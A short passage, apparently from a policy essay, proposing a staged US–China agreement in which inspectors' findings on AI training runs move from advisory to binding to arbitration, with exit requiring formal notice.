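The original text would have to set the date for each stage. In the first year, for example, inspectors' findings could be advisory. From the second, a finding could stand unless both the United States and China rejected it, and from the third, either government could take the other to arbitration over a disputed training run. A government that changed its mind about the next stage would have to give notice and leave the agreement, rather than just withhold a vote. The other parties would see it leaving, and inspectors would still be in its data centres.
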